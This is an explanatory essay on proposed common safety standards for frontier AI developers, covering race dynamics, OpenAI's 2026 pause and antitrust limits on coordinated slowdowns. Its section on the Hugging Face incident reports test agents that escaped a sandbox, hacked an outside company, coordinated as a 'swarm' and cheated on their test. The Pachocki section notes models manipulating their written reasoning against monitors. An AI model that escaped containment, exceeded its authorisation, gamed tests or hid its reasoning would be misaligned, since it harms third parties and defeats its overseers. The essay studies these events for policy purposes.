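# Common safety standards and priority for safety research in the run-up to AGI: feasibility and enforcement

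## What are common AI safety standards, and why are they being proposed now?

Common AI safety standards are rules that every developer of the most advanced AI systems would follow. They would specify which dangers a developer must test for, which safeguards it needs before going further, and which findings require it to stop. A related proposal is that, as AI approaches human ability across all kinds of tasks, research on keeping it under control should take priority over research on making it more capable. As of December 2026, no such standard binds all the leading developers. They largely set their own rules, as OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, conceded in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). The heads of three rival companies publicly called for firmer rules in summer 2026, and the idea has been close to the centre of AI policy since then.

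### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI able to do the full range of cognitive work that people do, though definitions vary. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, and in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* he says it is "probably only a few short years away". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, as worded in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A system could meet OpenAI's definition but not Hassabis's, so people would disagree about whether a rule that applied "at AGI" had taken effect. The main proposals avoid this by tying duties to something measurable. Hassabis would use scores on benchmarks, which are standardised tests of ability. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*,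 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes using the amount of computing that went into a model.

A frontier developer is a company or state body training models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, and to detect and contain their failures. Capability research aims to make them do more, or do it faster or cheaper. For example, teaching a model to write better software is capability research, while building a monitor that detects when the model cheats on its software tests is safety research. Some work is both. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, points out in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that training models on people's ratings of their answers was key to the first AI assistants, though it began as a technique for alignment, which means getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards.

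As of December 2026, the leading models work as agents that use computers and other tools to carry out tasks with many steps under little supervision. Some of these tasks are AI research. In September Lehane wrote that OpenAI's agents could do certain jobs that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still chose the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). Lehane and Amodei describe much the same facts but differ on what counts as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems in repeated rounds. Amodei says the process has started, while Lehane says the fully autonomous kind is not happening.

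### Standards, laws, audits and promises

People use "standard" to mean at least three things. A technical specification fixes a measurement or a format. For example, A4 paper is 210 by 297 millimetres, so sheets from any manufacturer fit the printer. A required process fixes what people do, such as restaurant kitchen staff checking and recording the fridge temperature even when the food is fine. A required outcome fixes the result and leaves the method open. A bicycle helmet has to keep the shock to the head below a limit in a drop test, but the manufacturer may use any foam that achieves this.

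Hassabis's plan includes all three kinds of standard. An agreed digital watermark for AI-generated images would be a specification, vetting key staff is a process, and passing a safety assessment before going on sale is an outcome. The public cares about outcomes, but outcome rules are the hardest to write for AI because each is only as good as the test used to check it.

A standard is also different from a promise, an audit and a law, although news coverage conflates them. If OpenAI announces that it will monitor what its models do during internal testing, that is a promise, which OpenAI can rewrite. If several developers agree on a text that specifies what the monitoring must cover, that text is a standard. An audit is an outsider's check on whether a developer does what the standard requires. A law lets the state punish a developer for falling short. Any of these can exist without the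 others. For example, a law can require "adequate monitoring" when nobody has agreed what adequate means.

Lehane backs mandatory federal requirements, state bills on the qualifications of auditors, and a voluntary industry standard as separate measures, and developers could start on the voluntary standard without waiting for government. Pachocki would turn the voluntary commitments that companies have already made, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities), into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

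### From a suggestion to a campaign

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI urged frontier developers to agree on shared safety principles and to tell each other about new risks, comparing this to how societies developed building codes and fire standards. Its one concrete example was a common standard for control evaluations, which test whether a developer could keep control of a model that was working against it. OpenAI also wanted minimal extra regulation for most developers and for almost all uses of the AI available at the time.

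Until June 2026, Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. On 10 June, Amodei called for binding rules modelled on aviation regulation. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed. That month, the Trump administration also froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

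Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an international forum at the G7 summit in June and set out the proposal in the Financial Times on 1 July. The US-led forum would establish accepted standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as the article is quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). On 14 July, Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. Industry would pay for most of it. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious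 enough.

The three plans agree on outside testing and on American leadership. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) notes that they differ on who should have final authority. Amodei favours a federal agency, Hassabis an industry-funded body under federal oversight, and Altman an international forum. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman, Elon Musk and even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed anything resembling a licence, praised Hassabis's version. Critics suspected regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry end up protecting its biggest members. Large developers do have the lawyers and security teams to get through a certification process that a start-up would struggle with. Hassabis's answer is to exempt every model below the frontier, which helps most small companies but not those trying to reach the frontier.

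### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

All three plans focus mainly on a model's public release, but the event that caused the most alarm involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment designed to cut them off from the internet. The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. The models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Beatrice Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and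 Meta* (2026) that Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in by itself, and had gone to the police before OpenAI traced the activity to its own tests. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

The attack did little damage, but the way it came about alarmed people. No human had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI had set them to work separately, yet they left notes for one another, divided up the labour and in places described themselves as a "swarm". One wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, but the attack went ahead. Of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves, 93% came from a group of 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The attack was also pointless, because most of the agents already had the answer they needed through cheating and carried on only because they had misjudged how OpenAI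 would mark it. An internal team had noticed some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour independently. One of their investigators suggested in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last such warning, though this is a personal judgement that nobody can check in advance. A review 30 days before release would never have applied to this model, so a standard meant to prevent a repeat has to cover models that developers train and run in-house.

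### The petition and the September essays

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement said that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow the whole frontier deliberately. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for doing so, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and Pachocki signed, along with the chief scientist of Meta's AI division and DeepMind's head of AI safety, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text.

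The signatories were a small minority of lab staff, though many were senior. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count in which they made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. They also disagreed among themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one Google signatory thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan is better than panicking. John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines preferred that developers design the mechanisms voluntarily before government stepped in. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" a danger that could end civilisation.

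Pachocki published "An Alien Mind" on 6 September, by which time OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development. He argues that developers can train a model to behave well in the situations they think of, but have no satisfactory theory of how it will behave in others, so they have to monitor it. OpenAI does this mainly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable because models can do more without writing anything out and are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He concludes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety bars exist. Three days later, Lehane said that if developers cannot meet certain safety bars without slowing the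 growth of capability, the safety bars should come first.

Amodei published a new essay the same month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that somebody independent can confirm what it is doing. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
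2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

He gives two reasons for the change of mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a badly aligned group of agents would attempt. He fears that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He offers no calculation for this forecast. He argues more convincingly that a slowdown makes sense now, though it made little sense in 2023. The models of 2023 could not deceive or act coherently enough for anyone to study those failures in them, and he compares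 trying to do so to studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models can, so an extra year or two would allow research that was impossible before. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the first step a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the premise behind much of this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They argue that it will change the world only as fast as people and institutions adopt it, and that ordinary policy can cope with the change.

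Narayanan and Kapoor base their case mainly on a distinction between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting those products adopted. Headlines focus on new methods, but adoption in safety-critical fields runs decades behind, they argue, because organisations and regulators move slowly. High benchmark scores are also a poor guide to effects in the real economy. They therefore expect there to be time to adapt, and would use it to reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks of any kind. They think drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, they oppose safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but do not object to laws on the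 harms AI does now.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that recursive self-improvement, which it predicts within two to ten years, would invalidate any estimate based on what AI cannot do today. The Hugging Face incident offers some present-day evidence for both sides. Slow adoption gave no protection, because the model responsible had not been adopted by anyone and did its damage from inside the company that built it. But the defence that worked was an ordinary one, in which the target's security team noticed an intruder and shut it out.

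Part of a common standard would suit Narayanan and Kapoor's programme quite well, because shared tests and prompt incident reports reduce uncertainty whichever side is right about superintelligence. A limit on the rate of progress would suit it less well, because it has a large downside if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Amodei's view used to be closer to theirs. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that a law written then would probably have missed them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to write rules for.

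## Why do competing developers not simply slow down, alone or by agreement?

A developer that slows down alone bears all the losses from its caution, while much of the benefit goes to others. If it agrees with its rivals that everyone will slow down, it may break competition law, which forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Still, OpenAI paused part of its training alone in 2026, and the law permits a good deal of cooperation on safety.

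### A race between two companies

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the first obstacle. Suppose two companies are racing to build AGI, and each can be careful or rush. Winning the race is worth 100. Each company loses 200 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The chance of disaster is 2% if neither rushes, 10% if one does and 20% if both do. A company that rushes alone wins 90% of the time. If both rush or neither does, they are equally likely to win.

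If both are careful, each has half a chance of winning 100 and a 2% chance of losing 200, which comes to 50 − 4 = 46. A company that rushes alone can expect 90 − 20 = 70, and its careful rival 10 − 20 = −10. If both rush, each can expect 50 − 40 = 10. From one company's point of view:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 46 | −10 |
| Company rushes | 70 | 10 |

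Rushing brings the company 70 instead of 46 if its rival is careful, and 10 instead of −10 if its rival rushes. So the company does better by rushing whatever its rival does, and the rival can make the same calculation. They both rush and get 10 each, though they could have had 46 each, and the chance of disaster is ten times higher. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the developers in July.

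The trap depends on the numbers. Against a careful rival, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the chance of winning, which is worth 40, and 8 points to the chance of disaster. Since 8% of 500 is 40, care wins once a disaster costs each company more than 500. (Against a rushing rival, the figure is 400.)

Companies might rush even though a catastrophe that killed millions of people would surely be worse than losing five times the prize. A company weighs its own losses, and most of the harm would fall on others. Companies also disagree about the danger. One that thinks rushing adds 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster, rather than 8, will rush unless it would lose more than 2,000 in a disaster.

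The third reason is that slowing down may not make a company any safer if its rival is rushing. In the example, the risk rises further when a second company rushes. Suppose instead that a single company rushing is enough to raise the risk to 20%. A company whose rival is rushing then faces a 20% risk whatever it does, so the possible disaster doesn't affect its decision and it might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model of when to invest. Investors normally wait when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. But if coming second is worth little and the catastrophe would hit everyone, the players in the model deploy early, however large the catastrophe.

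That result is bleak, but in my changed example both companies will be careful if each expects the other to be and the loss from a disaster exceeds about 222. Whether they race depends on what they believe about each other, so being able to check on a rival is very valuable.

*Strategic Preemption* takes the prize for granted. By contrast, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the prisoner's dilemma as the usual case for racing, then argues that people overestimate what the winner would gain and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the 70 in the table is mostly an illusion, because the rival will not stay careful for long. I find this convincing for a race that lasts years, in which companies can see and respond to each other's moves. The argument is weaker if a lead of a few months could become permanent, as people who expect rapid recursive self-improvement fear.

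### When knowing more makes things worse

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each team has a capability, *c*, between 0 and some maximum, that measures how fast it could build the technology without precautions. Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams, so at full enmity (*e* = 1) losing is worth no more to it than a disaster.

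Suppose two teams with full enmity have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and both know it. The weaker team can score at most 0.5, by taking no precautions. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to 0.3 but no higher, because any further precaution would let its rival overtake it. It then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

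Suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, only that each could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages two thirds. A team that knows it is slightly behind can tell how much caution it must give up to get in front, so the leader has to give up caution first to stay ahead. More teams and more enmity also raise the danger, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill for winning.

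This complicates the case for openness between developers, but in the model the harm comes from knowledge about capability. An inspector could confirm that a developer runs the required safeguards without telling its rivals how close it is to its next AI system. The model also leaves out a lot, since its teams choose once, cannot respond to each other or make agreements, and can cause a disaster only by winning the race. The Hugging Face incident, by contrast, came from AI systems that OpenAI was still testing.

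### What makes cooperation more likely

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treat the problem less mathematically in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They list five factors that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety:

- **High trust:** each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** each gains a lot if they all cooperate.
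- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- **Shared downside:** each loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

The last four correspond to the payoffs in the table, in the order 46, −10, 70 and 10. Trust is how likely a company thinks its rival is to be careful. With the original numbers, rushing has the higher payoff even against a rival who is certain to be careful, so trust alone would not make a company careful. The payoffs have to change. For instance, a fine of 25 for rushing would cut the 70 to 45 and the 10 to −15, and being careful would then have the higher payoff in both columns.

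### Spending safety on speed

Better safety techniques can reduce the risk without requiring anyone to slow down, but they can also fail to reduce it, and Robert Trager and co-authors have studied why. A developer with better techniques can keep its old speed and be safer, or it can go faster and end up about as exposed as before. Economists call the second response risk compensation, as when a driver takes corners faster after fitting better brakes.

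Suppose that, in the invented example, a disaster costs each company 700, which is enough to keep both careful, so the risk is 2%. Then somebody discovers a technique that halves the danger at every level of caution. The risk becomes 1% if both companies are careful, 5% if one rushes and 10% if both rush. Rushing against a careful rival now adds only 4 points to the chance of disaster, so it is profitable if a disaster costs less than 1,000. Against a rushing rival, the limit is 800. Since 700 is below both limits, both companies start to rush, and the risk rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%, even though the technique works as intended.

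I chose the numbers to produce this result. If the loss from a disaster had been 2,000, both companies would have stayed careful and the risk would have halved. But the example matters for the proposal to put safety research first, because more safety research makes the world safer only if something stops developers from using all of the improvement to go faster. A common standard could do that by setting a maximum level of risk instead of prescribing techniques.

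### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei thinks that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls this the "Race to the Top" and describes it as the theory behind founding Anthropic. In this theory, a careful company publishes safety techniques that others can copy. Its practices attract good researchers, so its competitors have to match them. Its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry.

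His best evidence comes from recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

In the example, this would reduce the lone rusher's advantage, because the careful company would get better staff and more customers. If a disaster meant a loss of 200, the lone rusher's chance of winning would have to fall from 90% to below 66% before being careful was the better choice whatever the rival did, which is a big change to expect from reputation. Amodei is also describing his own company's influence, and a practice that a rival adopts to please recruits is likely to require little sacrifice and be easy to see. Publishing a safety policy fits that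 description better than delaying a profitable model for six months.

He concedes that a leading company, though it has more influence over others, also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. He maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that this record justifies the strategy. Yet he now also wants legislation to slow frontier development, so he evidently does not think setting an example is enough.

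### OpenAI's pause in 2026

OpenAI, a leading developer, slowed down alone in summer 2026. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then approved these jobs to resume one at a time. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might have "Critical" hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that day that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required.

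The fullest account is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. When OpenAI published the account, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, but smaller training runs continued. OpenAI used the time to seal off its research systems and extend its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

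Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. No rival is known to have paused in response. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Both companies were giving some models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping. In September, agents again escaped from one of OpenAI's test environments. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reported that the earlier security upgrades had proved insufficient. By then, according to ABC News, OpenAI had also put off going public that year while it continued its safety work.

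OpenAI's pause shows that a developer can slow down alone, but OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to. Its systems were among those the agents had broken into, and its policy committed it to pausing. A two-week pause also sets a company back far less than the drop from a 50% to a 10% chance of winning in the invented example. The episode is decent evidence that a developer will stop briefly to fix a specific fault that threatens it directly, but weak evidence that one would hold back for a year while alignment research caught up.

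Anthropic had addressed that longer kind of pause in June. It said a pause by one company would be easier to arrange, but would mostly change which company was in the lead (The Irish Times, 2026). It favoured a pause that several well-funded developers could verify, with rules on what would start and end it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models, without such arrangements in place. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no developer paused.

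### An agreement to pause under American law

If both companies in the example could sign a binding promise to be careful, each would get 46 instead of 10. But competition law makes rivals wary of signing one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, or *per se*, whatever the justification, including agreements to fix prices or limit output.

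Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output. He applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under that scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves:

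- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
- If they all sign a formal agreement to pause, a court might condemn it outright.

A pause by competing developers is credible if they have made commitments, notify one another, check compliance and punish defectors. But those same features would help a plaintiff prove that the developers had an illegal agreement.

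A safety motive may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the country, and an industry could not ask a court to decide otherwise. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the harm could be catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who had bought nothing from them. But the companies would have to risk years of litigation to find out, with damages tripled if they lost. Even if the federal authorities approved, state attorneys general could still sue.

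On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed an antitrust class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), alleging that the four agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that this made subscriptions less valuable.

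Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses and relies almost entirely on what executives said in public. Amodei had written that certain conversations about safety would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman announced that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present Amodei's remark as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's as proof that they went ahead anyway. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. I doubt that public statements of support amount to an agreement to limit output, but the suit will make any company lawyer more nervous about the next joint announcement.

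### The German carmakers

European law is more explicit about technology. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit or control "technical development". Companies can defend an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it needs to and leaves real competition in place. A pact to make AI safer might give consumers a fair share of the benefit. It would be harder to show that limiting development promotes progress, though companies could argue that the limit prevents a disaster that would set the whole field back.

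In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million under this article. Daimler had also taken part but escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies held technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of the tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, but did not fix prices. The Commission found that they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and had agreed not to compete by doing so. It did not object to some of their other discussions, such as those on a standard design for the neck of the AdBlue tank.

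The comparison is imperfect, because the carmakers agreed to do less for public health, while AI developers would be agreeing to do more for public safety. But it does suggest that some safety agreements carry more legal risk than others. A joint limit on how fast capabilities may grow is much closer to what Article 101 prohibits than a requirement that every developer run certain tests, which any company can exceed.

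In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield assessed proposals for cooperation between AI developers, mainly under EU competition law. One was the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-minded project that was close to building AGI, and to help it instead. They found real legal risks, but thought companies could reduce them by designing the cooperation carefully. I take this to mean, for example, sharing test methods and incident reports but not discussing prices or release dates.

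Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, writes that Amodei wants an American waiver while Europe "has nobody to ask". That is nearly right, since companies in the EU have to assess their own agreements. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but it does not grant waivers.

### How the law protects standards bodies

Writing a minimum safety standard together is safer, but it can still lead to liability. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a society that wrote safety rules for boilers. Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at the leading maker of such devices sat on the committee responsible for that part of the rules. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the chairman then helped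 write the reply, which suggested that such devices were unsafe. The leading maker's sales staff used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it, because the men had used the authority it gave them.

An AI standards body could easily face the same problem. The people who know most about testing frontier models work for frontier developers, and they might have to decide whether a new competitor's safeguards are good enough.

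Congress has since reduced the risk for standards bodies. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts judge their standard-setting by the rule of reason. A body that notifies the federal authorities before a dispute arises also pays only actual damages if it loses, instead of triple damages. To qualify, it has to work openly, balance different interests, allow appeals and decide by consensus. Joint research ventures can get similar protection, which would suit shared safety research. But the 2004 law does not protect the companies taking part in a standards body, and it does not cover dividing markets or exchanging prices. An industry body like the one Hassabis proposes could probably use the law to write tests, but I would not rely on it to protect developers who agreed to limit their pace of development.

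### Do developers need an exemption?

Amodei writes that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are "legally challenging" and need government support, while Altman, according to ABC News, saw no need to wait. They can both be right because they are talking about different measures. Anthropic and OpenAI can each let in outside evaluators without promising each other anything, and they can help write shared tests through a properly run standards body. The legal difficulty applies to limits on the rate of progress, which Amodei's second step calls for.

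Developers asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Regulators and campaigners have not been sympathetic. Judging by the headline, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

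The fear of regulatory capture also has some basis here, because a slowdown that locked in the companies' current ranking would suit those in the lead. However, a narrow permission to coordinate would be much harder to abuse than a broad one. It could cover named safety tests and temporary pauses, with a government official present and the records open to inspection.

Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that a standards organisation might work under existing law. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they describe. These letters could be quick to get and easy to revise, but they would not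 stop a private lawsuit like *Buist*.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He also considers this solution the least likely to happen soon. Fortune reports that the *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, so they would find it hard to object to such a law.

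## What would a common standard have to require?

A standard is common only if two companies with the same model would make the same decisions about it. Most existing texts fall short of that because they require developers to set danger levels, run tests and plan safeguards, but let each developer choose all three.

The most complete official text is the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a simple way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

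Developers have also written their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares those of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The policies follow a similar outline, setting capability thresholds (levels of ability at which extra safeguards become mandatory) and describing tests, protection against theft, safeguards on release and conditions for halting.

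ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and keep improving. An auditor can certify a company against it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor checks only that it follows its process. A developer could record a serious danger, accept it under those criteria and keep its certificate. The certificate is therefore evidence of orderly management, but it provides very little information about whether a given model is safe.

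To see what a complete standard would add, imagine that two companies, Alder and Birch, are each training an identical model called Heron.

### Which models count

Laws usually cover models based on the amount of computing used to train them, counted in operations (single additions or multiplications). The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

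Suppose Heron's pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and reinforcement learning takes another 4 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above both lines. If Alder counted only pretraining, it would be below California's line, while Birch, counting everything, would be above it. California's law prevents this discrepancy by including later training in the total. A common standard would need the same rule, and another for the computing a company uses to generate training data or to train a larger model for Heron to learn from.

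Any fixed computing threshold will also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. A standard needs either a schedule for lowering the threshold or a second test based on what models can do.

### Capability thresholds

The EU Code requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Amodei's list includes the first three but has automated AI research instead of manipulation. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the European and Californian rules. The framework covers all four of the Code's dangers but sets no levels for manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory.

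Signatories to the Code must define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that their current model has not reached. However, each company decides where its tiers begin, so companies follow the same procedure but may use different thresholds.

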